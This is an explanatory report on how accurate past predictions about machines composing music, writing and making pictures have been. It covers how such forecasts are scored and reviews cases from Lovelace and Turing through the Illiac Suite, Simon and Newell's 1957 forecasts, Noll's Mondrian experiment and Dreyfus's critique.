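# How accurate past predictions about machines doing creative work have been

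## What a prediction about creative machines claims, and how to score it

People have been predicting what machines would do in the arts since 1843, when the English mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote that a calculating engine might one day compose music. Engineers, philosophers, economists and, more recently, users of prediction markets have since said that computers would write songs and novels, paint pictures and design products, or that they never would. Many of them gave dates, and many of those dates have passed. As of December 2026, machines produce songs, stories and pictures in very large numbers, so the predictions can be compared with results. How accurate were they, and did the people who were wrong make the same mistakes?

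No single mark can answer that, because the predictions do not all claim the same sort of thing.

### Four kinds of claim

The simplest kind of prediction names an event and a date. In the late 1950s, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two American founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years computers would write music that critics would value. Such a prediction can be scored as right or wrong once its date arrives.

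Other forecasters give the probability that something will happen by a certain date, such as a 70% chance that a machine-made song reaches the American Top 40 by 2030. No single result can prove such a forecast wrong, because outcomes with a 30% chance are common. Judging accuracy requires many forecasts from the same person or group, to check whether about 70% of the events they called 70% likely happened.

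Some predictions rank kinds of work by how soon machines will take them over, often without giving dates. For years the usual ranking put clerks and drivers near the front and composers and illustrators near the back. Such a ranking can be tested by comparing jobs in pairs. If machines do a large share of commercial illustration while people still drive most lorries, the ranking was wrong about that pair, regardless of how accurate any predicted dates were.

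Some predictions claim that machines will never do something. One good sonnet would refute "No machine will ever write a good sonnet", but no number of bad ones could prove it. A tally of such claims can therefore include failures but no successes. These claims also tend to depend on a word like "good" or "original", which a defender can define more strictly once a machine has written the sonnet. Changing the standard for success after the prediction is on record is called moving the goalposts. Enthusiasts do it too, when a deadline arrives and they say they had meant a much weaker result all along.

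These kinds of prediction can be hard to tell apart. "Not in my lifetime" sounds like a claim of impossibility, but it is a dated claim whose deadline is the speaker's death, and nobody knows when that will be.

### When has a machine written a pop song?

Take the sentence "machines will write pop songs". Whether it has come true depends on which of four stages the speaker had in mind.

A machine-made pop song is *feasible* once a well-funded laboratory could build a system that produces one, even if none has. AI Impacts is a research group that polls AI researchers about the future. Its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it in less than a year if it chose to. Outsiders cannot directly observe whether a lab could do this.

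People scoring a prediction can observe a *demonstration*, meaning that at least one machine-made song exists and its makers have shown it publicly. A demonstration proves that the task is feasible, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it isn't, because a laboratory may have had no interest in pop songs or may have kept its results private. Levermore (2023) had this problem when he graded the forecasts from the 2016 survey. He could count only what laboratories had disclosed, so he thought his tally of achieved tasks was probably too low.

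*Acceptance* means that listeners, critics, juries or buyers treat the machine's song as they treat human ones. Chart success is one kind of evidence for it. On 13 November 2026 a ballad called "The Adult I Dreamed Of" went to No. 1 on the Top 100 of Melon, South Korea's largest music streaming platform, and was still there a week later, according to The Korea Times' *AI-generated song's chart success draws mixed reactions* (2026). Blind tests, in which judges do not know which works a machine made, are another kind. In a 2025 survey for the streaming service Deezer, 97% of people could not tell two machine-made songs from a human one, as reported by Wendel (2026) in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*. But failing to tell songs apart is weaker evidence of acceptance than liking them, and a chart position is a better measure of liking.

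*Deployment* means that machines do a substantial share of the paid or published work. At Deezer, that share depends on whether one counts tracks delivered or tracks streamed. The company receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which on peak days is more than half of everything delivered to it. Yet these tracks draw only 1–3% of its streams, and Wendel adds that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Deezer also keeps such tracks out of its recommendations, so the low share partly reflects its own policy. A month later, Wendel (2026) reported in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. This is compatible with the low share of streams, since one such track among hundreds is enough to put a listener in the 57%.

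Suppose someone predicted in 2016 that machines would be making our pop music within ten years. A fair checker would mark that right after looking at Melon, but wrong after looking at what people listen to on Deezer.

A prediction also needs to define "machine-made." Two producers planned the Korean hit, wrote the lyrics and edited the result, and they used Suno, an app that generates music, for the vocals. The Korean press calls the song AI-generated. If that term means a work that a model made almost wholly from instructions, the song is better described as AI-assisted. A forecast that "an AI song" would top a national chart came true in November 2026 if AI-assisted songs count, but otherwise remained open.

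### What counts as coming true

A careful forecaster deals with these problems in advance by stating a resolution criterion, the observable event that settles whether the prediction came true. The 2016 survey had one for pop music. According to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), the system must compose a song "good enough to reach the US Top 40" and output the whole song as an audio file. The audio requirement is precise because it rules out a computer-written tune that a human band then records. The Top 40 requirement is less precise than it looks, because a good enough song can miss the chart for lack of promotion and another can reach it as a joke.

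The nearest American case shows how much a forecast's score depends on such details. "Rubberz", by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, reached No. 58 on the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart, in the summer of 2026. He denied that it was AI-generated. Stereogum's *Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Seemingly Confirmed As AI-Generated By Treblo Exec* (2026) reports that a co-founder of Treblo, a song-generating program, then appeared to confirm that his software had made it. The song would have fulfilled a forecast of "a Hot 100 hit" but not one of "a Top 40 hit", and it would have fulfilled neither if the criterion required the artist to admit that the song was AI-generated.

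Sometimes an outside body changes the criterion for scoring a prediction. A version of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" with AI-generated vocals and drums reached No. 2 among Australian singles on the country's official chart in May 2026. In August the industry association that runs the chart barred wholly AI-generated tracks and limited entry to songs written by people, with people performing the lead vocal and main instruments (McGuirk 2026, *Australia bans AI-generated music*). In Wendel's survey, 60% of streaming users want fully AI-generated tracks kept off the major charts. Under the new rule, anyone who had bet on a wholly machine-made Australian No. 1 by 2028 will lose, even if such a track is the most played in the country.

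Even with written criteria, someone has to judge whether a machine has achieved a task. Levermore judged that machines had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks in the 2016 survey by February 2023. His 90% confidence interval was wide, from 7 to 15, even though the question was about the past.

### Medians, and the years for 10%, 50% and 90%

A group's forecast is usually summarized by the median, the middle answer when all the answers are in order. Suppose five people expect a machine-written bestseller in 5, 8, 10, 30 and 200 years. The median is 10 years. The mean is about 51 years, which isn't close to anyone's answer and is that high mainly because one person said 200. The median can also include an answer of "never", which can't be averaged.

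A median still doesn't show how unsure each person was, so surveys often collect three dates instead of one: the number of years until the event has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having become feasible. For the Top 40 song, the median answers in 2016 were 5, 10 and 20 years, or 2021, 2026 and 2036. The middle date means the researchers thought the event was as likely to come after 2026 as before, so they would not be wrong just because 2026 passed without it. Only the lack of such a song by the end of 2036 would count heavily against them, because they gave it a 90% chance by then.

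The date experts give also depends partly on how a survey words the question, an influence called a framing effect. AI Impacts reversed the question for other researchers, asking for the chance that the song would be feasible within 10 years. Consistent answers would have come out near 50%, but the median was 27.5%.

### The Brier score

For forecasts that come with probabilities, the standard measure is the Brier score, which the American weather forecaster Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared gap between the probability given and what happened:

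Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

The Brier score is the average of (pᵢ − oᵢ)² over all forecasts, where pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% probability scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

| Probability given | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
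|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 |

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is the score to beat. Someone who picks probabilities at random does worse, averaging about 0.33. The score penalizes confident mistakes heavily because it squares the errors, and exaggerating confidence worsens the expected score. A person who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so, and 0.25 by saying 90%.

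A forecaster who correctly gives an event a 70% chance would expect a score of 0.21, so hard questions produce middling scores even for good forecasters. Metaculus, a website that pools the forecasts of thousands of people, used this argument to defend its community's score of 0.207 on 64 yes-or-no questions about AI. Metaculus was assessing its own forecasts, but the arithmetic is sound. Its simulation also showed that 64 questions are a small sample, since a crowd with perfectly calibrated probabilities would still have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Other AI forecasts have similar scores. Levermore got 0.21 for the 2016 researchers, and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage gave himself 0.22 in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018), describing that score as slightly better than chance. Most periods have far fewer than 64 predictions about art and music, so their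 Brier scores are rough indications at best.

### Actual wait over predicted wait

The Brier score is of little use for most of the history, because hardly anybody gave probabilities before the surveys. It is also useless for a median date taken alone, because the forecaster has given a 50% chance that the event happens by that date, which scores 0.25 whether or not it does. A second measure works in these cases: the time the event actually took divided by the time the forecaster said it would take.

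If someone in 1970 expected an event in 20 years and it happened in 2010, the ratio of the actual wait to the predicted wait is 40/20 = 2. Had it happened in 1980, the ratio would be 0.5. A ratio is fairer than a count of years because a ten-year error is far worse on a five-year forecast than on a fifty-year one. If the event has not happened, the wait so far gives a minimum ratio. In 2026, an unfulfilled ten-year forecast from 2000 has a ratio of at least 2.6. An unfulfilled thirty-year forecast from 2016 has a ratio of at least a third, so it is too early to judge its accuracy.

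"Within ten years" is a deadline, so the prediction is correct if the event happens in the second year, even though the ratio is 0.2. One prediction can also have several ratios, one for each stage, and the ratio is usually smaller for demonstration than for deployment.

Levermore recalculated the survey's score as if the researchers had made every predicted wait 1.5 times longer, then as if they had divided every wait by 1.5. Either change raised the score from 0.21 to above 0.25, which is worse than saying 50% to everything. So the researchers were about right on the pace across the whole set of tasks, though they could still have made large errors on particular tasks that cancelled out.

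### Which predictions survive to be scored

People are more likely to remember bold predictions than cautious ones, so the surviving record probably makes past forecasters look rasher than they were. A professor who said in 1965 that computers would do any human job within twenty years gets quoted for decades, unlike a colleague who said it was hard to tell. Surveys help because they also record the cautious answers, but people with strong views may be more likely to respond. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for their 2016 survey, in which they contacted 1,634 researchers and 21% replied. The respondents did resemble the non-respondents fairly closely in seniority and country of origin.

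Predictions whose dates haven't yet passed also distort the record. A forecast for 2050 can be settled today only if the event has already happened, so the long-range forecasts with results are mostly those in which machines succeeded earlier than predicted. Forecasts that will prove too optimistic can't be scored yet. This bias makes recent forecasters look too cautious. Earlier forecasters look too eager because their failures are famous. Both effects are hard to measure.

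### Rules and training

The type of machine the forecaster had in mind also matters. For most of the period, creative programs followed rules that a person had written by hand. To compose a melody, the programmer might specify which notes may follow which, forbid certain leaps and require the tune to end on its home note. The computer then picked notes at random and rejected any that broke a rule. Such a program can surprise its author, but it works only within a style that someone has written down as rules. A trained model instead starts from a large collection of human work, such as millions of recordings or pages of text. During training, the model repeatedly predicts a missing or following piece of that material, and the computer adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers to make the next prediction slightly more accurate. The model learns the regularities of choruses from examples,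 without anyone writing down what a chorus is, and its range grows with the collection and the computing power used. Its dependence on human work is also why musicians object to it, and why the Australian chart rules that McGuirk described admit only music that people made with legal AI services. A forecaster in 1960 who judged the future by hand-written rules was considering a technology that would contribute little to the songs of 2026.

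## The first claims and the first ten-year forecast, 1843 to 1968

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published a translation of the Italian engineer Luigi Menabrea's account of the Analytical Engine, with long notes of her own. The English mathematician Charles Babbage had designed the Engine to do arithmetic mechanically, taking its instructions from punched cards like those that controlled the patterns on a Jacquard loom, but he never completed one. In one note Lovelace suggested that the Engine might compose music, and in another she denied that it could originate anything.

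### What Lovelace thought the Engine could do

She makes the suggestion about music in the opening note, where she argues that the Engine could act on things other than numbers. If someone could express the relations between pitched sounds in a form the machine could handle, it might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music" of any length or complexity. She makes the denial in the last note, writing that the Engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate any thing" and can do whatever people know how to order it to do.

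The two are consistent because the remark about music depends on an "if": the Engine can produce new results, but only from laws that people supply. A person first has to work out the laws of harmony and put them on cards. The Engine can then produce a piece that nobody has heard, just as it can solve an equation that nobody has solved. Lovelace stated explicitly that, for the equations, people needed to know only the series of operations. She also imagined people inventing laws at will and running the Engine on them to get results they "might not otherwise have thought of obtaining", though she expected little from this beyond philosophical amusement.

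Fuegi and Francis point out in *Lovelace & Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 'Notes'* that Babbage concentrated on what his designs could do with numbers. Lovelace wrote that she did not know whether he had ever seen his machine as capable of more than that.

The music remark is a safe forecast because it has a condition, a "might" and no date, and it is about how complex the music could be, not whether anyone would enjoy it. The condition was first met 113 years later, and the prediction then came true. The remark about originating describes one machine and the instructions people then knew how to give it, but later writers often treated it as a claim that no computer could ever create.

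### A sonnet from felt emotion

By 1949 a few electronic computers were running, and newspapers were calling them brains. Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon in Manchester, objected in a public lecture. He said he would not accept a machine as the equal of a brain until it wrote a sonnet or a concerto because of its own thoughts and feelings, rather than by "the chance fall of symbols", and knew that the work was its own. He added that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes or grief when its valves fused, so he plainly expected no machine to qualify.

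Anyone can check whether a machine has written a sonnet, but there is no agreed way to check whether it did so out of feeling, as Jefferson demanded. A defender of Jefferson can therefore say that his condition remains unmet, however good the poem is.

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed testing a machine by having an interrogator question it and a person in writing and try to tell them apart. In it, the mathematician Alan Turing quoted Jefferson and argued that if only felt emotion counts, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine. By the same reasoning, the only way to know that another person thinks is to be that person. People instead credit one another with thought because of what they say and do, and Turing wanted machines judged the same way.

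He then imagined an oral examination of the sonnet-writer, like those universities use to find out whether students understand a subject or have learnt it by rote. The examiner asks why the opening line says "a summer's day" and not "a spring day", and the machine replies that "a spring day" wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubted that Jefferson would dismiss a machine that could keep this up as "an easy contrivance".

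The reply works if the argument is about evidence, but it is weaker if feeling is the whole point, because Turing replaced the emotion behind the poem with a conversation about the poem. He did so openly, and he conceded that consciousness held some mystery. The change gave him a test that somebody could one day run. After Turing's death, Jefferson recalled that his friend had been sure a machine would soon write a sonnet that another computer might enjoy, though perhaps not one Jefferson could understand.

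Turing also responded to Lovelace. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that she had reported only a lack of evidence that the Engine could think for itself, which left open whether it could. He then answered two stronger versions of her remark. The first was that a machine can never do anything really new, and Turing asked who could be certain that his own original work had not grown out of what he had been taught. The second was that a machine can never take anyone by surprise. Turing replied that machines often surprised him, usually because he had worked out too hastily what they would do. He expected a critic to credit the surprise to Turing's own mind, which would lead back to Jefferson's objection.

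Turing gives a better answer near the end of the paper, where he proposes building a simple program, something like a child's mind, and teaching it. He wrote that the teacher would be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the pupil. Lovelace had assumed that a person supplies the rules, so her remark doesn't cover a machine that gets its rules from teaching. Nobody had such a machine working well in 1950. Turing had experimented with one, but thought his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

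Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes of questions, but he gave no date for when a machine would write a sonnet.

### How a computer wrote a string quartet

In the mid-1950s two men at the University of Illinois used a computer to compose music, as Lovelace had supposed someone might. Lejaren Hiller was a chemist who also composed, and Leonard Isaacson was a mathematician. In recollections held by the University at Buffalo, Hiller called the project "a bootleg job at night" on the Illinois computer, the ILLIAC. He adapted a program he had written to study rubber molecules. It traced a long molecule as a path of random steps within set limits, and he realised that with different limits the path could be a melody.

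*Experimental Music* (Hiller and Isaacson, 1959) describes the method. The computer generated random whole numbers, up to about a thousand a second, each of which stood for a note. It then tested each number against rules of composition expressed as arithmetic. If a note passed every test, the computer stored it as the next note of the piece. Otherwise, it discarded the note and tried another. Sometimes no note could pass, so the program erased part of the piece and made a fresh start.

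One rule required the melody to follow any move larger than a whole tone with a move of a whole tone or less. Suppose the melody has leapt from C up to G. If the computer then draws the E below, the note fails, because G to E is three semitones and a whole tone is two. If it draws the A above, the note passes, and the next test checks whether the recent melody still fits within an octave.

The result was the *Illiac Suite*, a string quartet whose four movements Hiller and Isaacson called experiments. The first goes from single melodies to two and then four voices under a few rules of strict counterpoint, the traditional discipline of combining independent melodies. The second starts with random notes and adds rules until they all apply. In the third, the computer also chose rhythms, loudness and ways of playing the strings, and wrote in a more modern style with all twelve notes of the scale.

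For most of the last movement Hiller and Isaacson gave up pass-or-fail rules and used transition probabilities, the chances of moving from the present note to each possible next one. They made a table of the thirteen intervals from a repeated note up to an octave and gave each a weight. One set of weights favoured harmonious intervals, running from 13 for a repeated note down to 1 for the tritone, a dissonant interval of six semitones. Another set favoured small steps, from 13 for a repeated note down to 1 for the octave. They also added the two sets together. The chance of an interval is its share of the total weight:

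P(interval) = weight of the interval / sum of all the weights

Each separate set adds up to 91, and the combined set adds up to 182. A perfect fifth has a harmonic weight of 11, which gives 11/91, or 12.1%.

| Interval | Harmonic weights | Small-step weights | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated note | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Semitone | 3.3% | 13.2% | 8.2% |
| Major third | 9.9% | 9.9% | 9.9% |
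| Tritone | 1.1% | 7.7% | 4.4% |
| Perfect fifth | 12.1% | 6.6% | 9.3% |
| Octave | 13.2% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The computer chose each interval at random, with some intervals weighted to be more likely than others. In parts of the movement, the weights also depended on the previous interval and on the distance from C, the home note. A sequence in which the chance of each event depends on the ones before it is called a Markov chain.

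Hiller and Isaacson set these weights from musical theory. They thought the combined set might come close to ordinary melodic writing, and remarked that it might be interesting to compare it with a count of the intervals in real music. If they had put the results of such a count in the table, the machine would have been learning from examples on a tiny scale. They wanted a small table because computers of the time had serious difficulty storing large amounts of information.

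### What people made of it

A quartet of one professional cellist and three graduate students premiered the first three movements in Urbana on 9 August 1956. Newspapers across the country ran a wire story, and the *Washington Post* published an article headlined "'Brain' Makes like Bach for Scientists". Hiller and Isaacson attributed the attention to novelty. Some musicians took a more serious interest, including the composer Vladimir Ussachevsky, who travelled from Columbia University to ask about the work and helped get the score published in 1957.

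Later opinion of the music was poor. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, the *Fortune* journalist Burck (1964) wrote that by common consent the *Suite* was "no great shakes", and that one of the more moderate remarks about it was that repeated hearings tend to exasperate. He compared computer composition to Dr Johnson's dog walking on its hind legs, which is not done well, though people are surprised that it is done at all. Burck wrote for a business magazine and named no critic, so his article is better evidence of the *Suite*'s general reputation than of considered critical opinion.

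In the foreword to the score of *Illiac Suite for String Quartet*, Hiller and Isaacson told musicians that they had sampled the computer's output without bias, so that the *Suite* would be typical of it rather than a selection of the best. They called the score "a laboratory notebook" and said that presenting a work of art was not their main aim. The *Suite* therefore shows what the computer typically produced, not how good computer music could have been in 1956. Someone with a good ear who was free to choose the best passages could probably have made a better piece from the same output.

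The *Suite* was a demonstration, and it settled Lovelace's conditional: people could express enough of the laws of music for a machine to follow.

### Simon and Newell's four predictions

On 14 November 1957, fifteen months after the premiere, Herbert Simon cited the ILLIAC's music as evidence for a much bolder claim. He was speaking at the banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He and Allen Newell had prepared the speech together, and the society's journal published it early the next year as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). The economics blog Conversable Economist reproduces the main passages.

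Simon made four predictions for the next ten years:

1. A digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it.
2. A digital computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A digital computer would write music that critics accepted "as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

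The pair had reason for confidence because they and their colleague J. C. Shaw had written a program that found proofs in mathematical logic. Burck reports that at least one of its proofs was shorter and more elegant than the published one. Simon told the banquet that the world already contained "machines that think, that learn, and that create".

The chess prediction did not come true until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Sullivan (1997), in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, could think of no closer match for the predicted theorem than a 1996 computer proof of a conjecture that a person had posed in the 1930s. Psychologists came to use computer models widely, but most of their theories had not taken that form by 1967 and never did.

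### The music prediction, word by word

The music prediction is better worded than many later forecasts because it specifies critics as the judges and "considerable aesthetic value" as the standard. A demonstration would not have fulfilled it, since the *Illiac Suite* already existed. In this report's terms, Simon and Newell predicted acceptance rather than deployment, so one good piece might have been enough.

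The prediction also leaves open how many critics have to agree, whether they must know that a computer wrote the piece, and whether it counts if a composer picks the best of the computer's output. Simon introduced the whole list as predictions to be realized within ten years, so the music had to be both written and accepted by November 1967. Without that introduction, the prediction that within ten years a computer "will write" music that "will be accepted" could mean that the acceptance might come later. Counting from publication moves the deadline to early 1968, which doesn't change the result.

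Simon's evidence was thin. He said that the ILLIAC composed music using, he believed, the counterpoint of Palestrina, the sixteenth-century Italian composer. An unnamed "competent judge" had told him that the product was "aesthetically interesting". Strict counterpoint governed only half of the *Suite*, and its composers had just described the work as a research record. Even if the judge was right, "interesting" is much weaker than the "considerable aesthetic value" that Simon forecast critics would recognize, and he cited only one listener. The music would have to improve a great deal in ten years to meet the forecast, and Simon had no earlier computer music from which to judge the rate of improvement.

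### Computer music by the deadline

*Two Pioneering Projects from the Early History of Computer-Aided Algorithmic Composition* (2012) reports that researchers had completed a startling number of experiments in generating music by computer by 1970, when Hiller surveyed the field. In France, Pierre Barbaud and Roger Blanchard programmed a Gamma 3 computer with rules of harmony. It produced the theme of the film *Chronique d'un été*, and Time's *The Machine Closes In*, from the early 1960s, reported that French teenagers were dancing to it. That is a kind of acceptance, though not by critics. Barbaud thought some of the machine's chamber works were better than some of Schoenberg's, but he was praising his own project.

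He and Blanchard made a rasher prediction than Simon's, saying that machines could immediately replace every composer of popular tunes and many serious composers. That did not happen. *Time*'s writer had already noticed the difficulty that someone would have to sort the good output from the junk, join the good parts together and add passages, and that this person "could come to be known as" a composer.

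The strongest candidate for meeting Simon's standard was *ST/10*, a piece for ten instruments by Iannis Xenakis, a Greek composer working in Paris. In 1962 he had an IBM computer calculate its notes from probability formulas he had chosen. Critics took Xenakis seriously, but he had already used the same mathematics by hand and he edited the computer's output, so critics who admired the piece were mostly admiring his work. Today the piece would be called computer-assisted. If it counts, the prediction came true five years early, though "a digital computer will write music" is an odd description of how the piece was made.

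Computers also wrote verse. Burck describes a project in California whose programmers sorted several thousand words into groups, set sentence patterns and rhyming rules, and had the machine pick words at random to fit. This was a clear example of what Jefferson had called the chance fall of symbols. One line was "Yes, I am not the jade organ's leather programer's recipe." R. M. Worthy, who led the work, said that a machine would need some kind of experience before it could write a significant sentence.

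Burck himself predicted that computers would be mass-producing popular tunes more cheaply than professional songwriters in "twenty years or so", or by about 1984. The flood of machine-made songs that Deezer now receives began roughly sixty years after he wrote, so the actual wait was about three times as long as he predicted. He thought that programming a computer to write deep or complex music would take more talent, time and money than writing the piece oneself. He said much the same of a program to match Shakespeare, since the programmer would first have to decide exactly what makes Shakespeare good and then write it down as rules. He was right about hand-written rules but wrong about computers, because he assumed that someone had to write the rules.

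### Simon's defence

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked Simon and Newell's forecasts before their deadline. With three years left, however, Burck reported that Simon still thought the forecast justified and was sticking to it. In Burck's summary, the computer has only to write "music of aesthetic value". This leaves out the word "considerable" and the requirement that critics accept the music, perhaps to save space. The short version is much easier to meet, since any one admirer of the *Illiac Suite* could have said in 1964 that it had already come true.

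Newell and Simon had by then also defined creativity as producing "effective surprise" in other people and in the creator. They argued that once a program became complex enough to do that, people would have to call it creative or change their definition. This is a reasonable position in philosophy, but it does not support the forecast, which required critics' approval and did not mention surprise. Burck objected that any computer can produce something new but trivial or incomprehensible. Newell and Simon freely admitted that no computer had come near a Beethoven symphony, *Crime and Punishment* or a Cézanne landscape, but their forecast had not required work of that stature.

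As worded in 1957, the prediction failed. Critics in 1967 did not generally credit any computer with music of considerable value, and the best case for the prediction depends on crediting a machine with a composer's work. Thirty years after the deadline, Sullivan could not name even a partial match for the music prediction and asked an internet mailing list whether anyone knew of one. He was not a music specialist, so his failure to name one proves little, but he had found something to say about each of the other three predictions.

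### Noll's Mondrian

Meanwhile, a machine-made picture did well with a different kind of judge. A. Michael Noll, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories in New Jersey, had a computer and a plotter that drew straight lines on film. He chose a painting that this equipment could imitate, Piet Mondrian's *Composition with Lines* (1917), which has short black vertical and horizontal bars scattered over a white ground within a cropped circle.

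*Human or Machine* (Noll, 1966) describes how the program placed bars at random within a circle, each equally likely to be vertical or horizontal, and chose their lengths and widths at random between fixed limits. It shortened the bars near the top of the circle, as Mondrian had. Noll adjusted the program by trial and error until the overall effect was reasonably similar to Mondrian's.

He then showed both pictures to 100 people, all but two of them Bell Labs employees. He used photocopies so that photographic quality would not give the answer away, and he switched the labels "A" and "B" between viewers. Each person said which picture they preferred and which they thought the computer had made. Half stated their preference before learning that a computer had made one of the pictures.

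Of the 100 people, 59 preferred the computer's picture to the Mondrian, and only 28 correctly identified which was the computer's. Knowing beforehand that a computer was involved made no difference to their preferences.

Noll reported both figures as statistically different from chance, but the evidence for a preference is weaker. If nobody had a preference, 59 or more people would choose the computer's picture about 4% of the time, and a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur about 9% of the time. The safe conclusion is that people liked the computer's picture at least as well as the Mondrian.

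People who could not tell the pictures apart would have guessed right about half the time, and 28% is much too far below that to be luck. These viewers saw a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Many expected a computer to produce something orderly, so they took Mondrian's picture, the more orderly one, for the machine's. Of the 31 clerks, typists and other non-technical staff, 13% were right, against 35% of the 69 technical staff. Noll printed a chi-square value (a measure of how strongly two groupings are related) of nearly 150 for that gap, but with 100 people and two groups the value cannot exceed 100. His percentages give about 5, so the gap is probably real but much less certain than he said.

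Noll was cautious about his results. His viewers had little or no artistic training and were used to new technology, and he thought artists might have answered differently. He had used one Mondrian and one computer picture, and the photocopies did not preserve scale or paint. His paper treated the computer as a medium under the programmer's complete control. By 2023 he was making a stronger claim. Replying to the critic Jed Perl, who had dismissed the picture, he said the experiment was to some extent "a crude Turing test of machine intelligence", as quoted in HOLO's *Computer Art Pioneer A. Michael Noll Strikes Back at Critic* (2023).

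Among ordinary viewers, the picture reached a standard of acceptance that the music prediction missed. Within nine years of Simon's speech, they judged it without labels beside a famous painter's work and treated it as equal or better. Critics, whom Simon had named as his judges, took no part. The art magazine *Studio International* (1967) praised the experiment rather than the picture, calling Noll's work "a fascinating experiment" and repeating his percentages. The picture's first prize, in August 1965, came from the magazine *Computers and Automation*, as *Michael Noll's "Human or Machine"* notes.

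Noll had also given his computer an easier task than writing music that critics would value for its own sake, which Simon and Newell had predicted a computer would do. He started from a composition by Mondrian, in a style that was already close to random and that his plotter could draw, and he tuned the program against the original.

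## Sceptics, an expert poll and a program that imitated Bach, 1965 to 2003

Two years before Simon and Newell's ten years were up, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared their field to alchemy. Dreyfus taught at MIT and wrote his paper for the RAND Corporation, a Californian research institute best known for military work. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) quoted all four of Simon's banquet predictions. He hoped AI researchers would meet in November 1967 to compare them with what had happened.

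### What Dreyfus made of the music prediction

Dreyfus checks two of the four predictions in his introduction. A leading figure in the field had praised a program for finding a geometrical proof that mathematicians had supposedly missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus found that the program had proved an elementary theorem about triangles with two equal sides, and that Pappus of Alexandria had known the proof in about 300 AD. He also reported that the chess program Newell and Simon wrote with J. C. Shaw had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves in October 1960.

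Dreyfus did not check the music prediction in his introduction, and the survey that follows covers game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, with no heading for the arts. He set the arts aside because he thought philosophers were wrong to start by arguing about whether robots could love or create, when nobody had established whether a computer could read a sentence or recognise a shape as a child does.

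He did, however, quote a passage showing how quickly the music prediction had changed. In 1958, a year after the banquet, Newell, Shaw and Simon recalled having predicted that a computer would "compose music that is regarded as aesthetically significant". This version leaves out the critics and replaces "possessing considerable aesthetic value" with "aesthetically significant". Dreyfus was interested in the passage's claims about problem solving and did not mention the difference. The looser wording was in print nine years before the deadline, so Burck was not the first to shorten the prediction when he wrote about it in 1964.

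### The man in the tree

Dreyfus's main argument was about how to interpret early success. In each of his four areas, he found that a striking early result on an easy task was followed by slow progress and then disappointment. Translation was the costliest example. Researchers built a mechanical dictionary by 1954, and five US government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years without getting a good translation. They mostly got a better idea of how hard grammar and meaning are.

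An optimist could accept all of this and say that the work was getting harder as it neared the goal. Dreyfus thought the approach might never reach the goal. Two AI researchers had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal", and he answered that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon. The man would be closer to the moon, but he could never reach it by climbing.

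The *Illiac Suite* fits this argument well, though Dreyfus did not use it. Its most successful parts followed strict counterpoint, which teachers had already written down as rules. Anyone who expected good music by 1967 had to assume that the rest of composition could be reduced to rules too.

He then sorted intelligent activities into four areas, according to whether a program for a digital computer could do them.

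| Dreyfus's area | His examples | His verdict on digital computers | Results since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association, where meaning doesn't matter | Memory games, word-by-word translation | They can do it | They did it |
| Simple formal tasks with exact rules | Noughts and crosses, draughts | They can do it | They did it |
| Complex formal tasks, too large to calculate in full | Chess, go | They can do it only to a small extent | Programs beat the best players at chess in 1997 and at go in 2016 |
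| Everyday activities whose rules nobody can state | Riddles, natural translation, recognising distorted patterns | They cannot do it | Programs translate well and recognise faces and handwriting |

He did not place music or painting in any row, but by his description they belong in the last one, since people learn them from examples and judge them by context.

Dreyfus put dates on very little of this. He noted that Simon's deadline for a program to become world chess champion was only two years away and that no program could yet play even amateur chess, which implied that Simon would miss the deadline. Simon did miss it, and the music prediction failed too. But Dreyfus's description of current programs was soon out of date, because in 1967 an MIT program called Mac Hack beat him at chess.

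His larger claim was about what digital computers could ever do, and he gave no date for it. He argued that people use information on the edge of their attention, tell the essential from the incidental, and tolerate ambiguity. A digital computer could do none of these things, he thought, however clever its program, because it works in discrete, unambiguous steps. Further progress would need "computers of an entirely different sort", and the only existing model for one was the brain.

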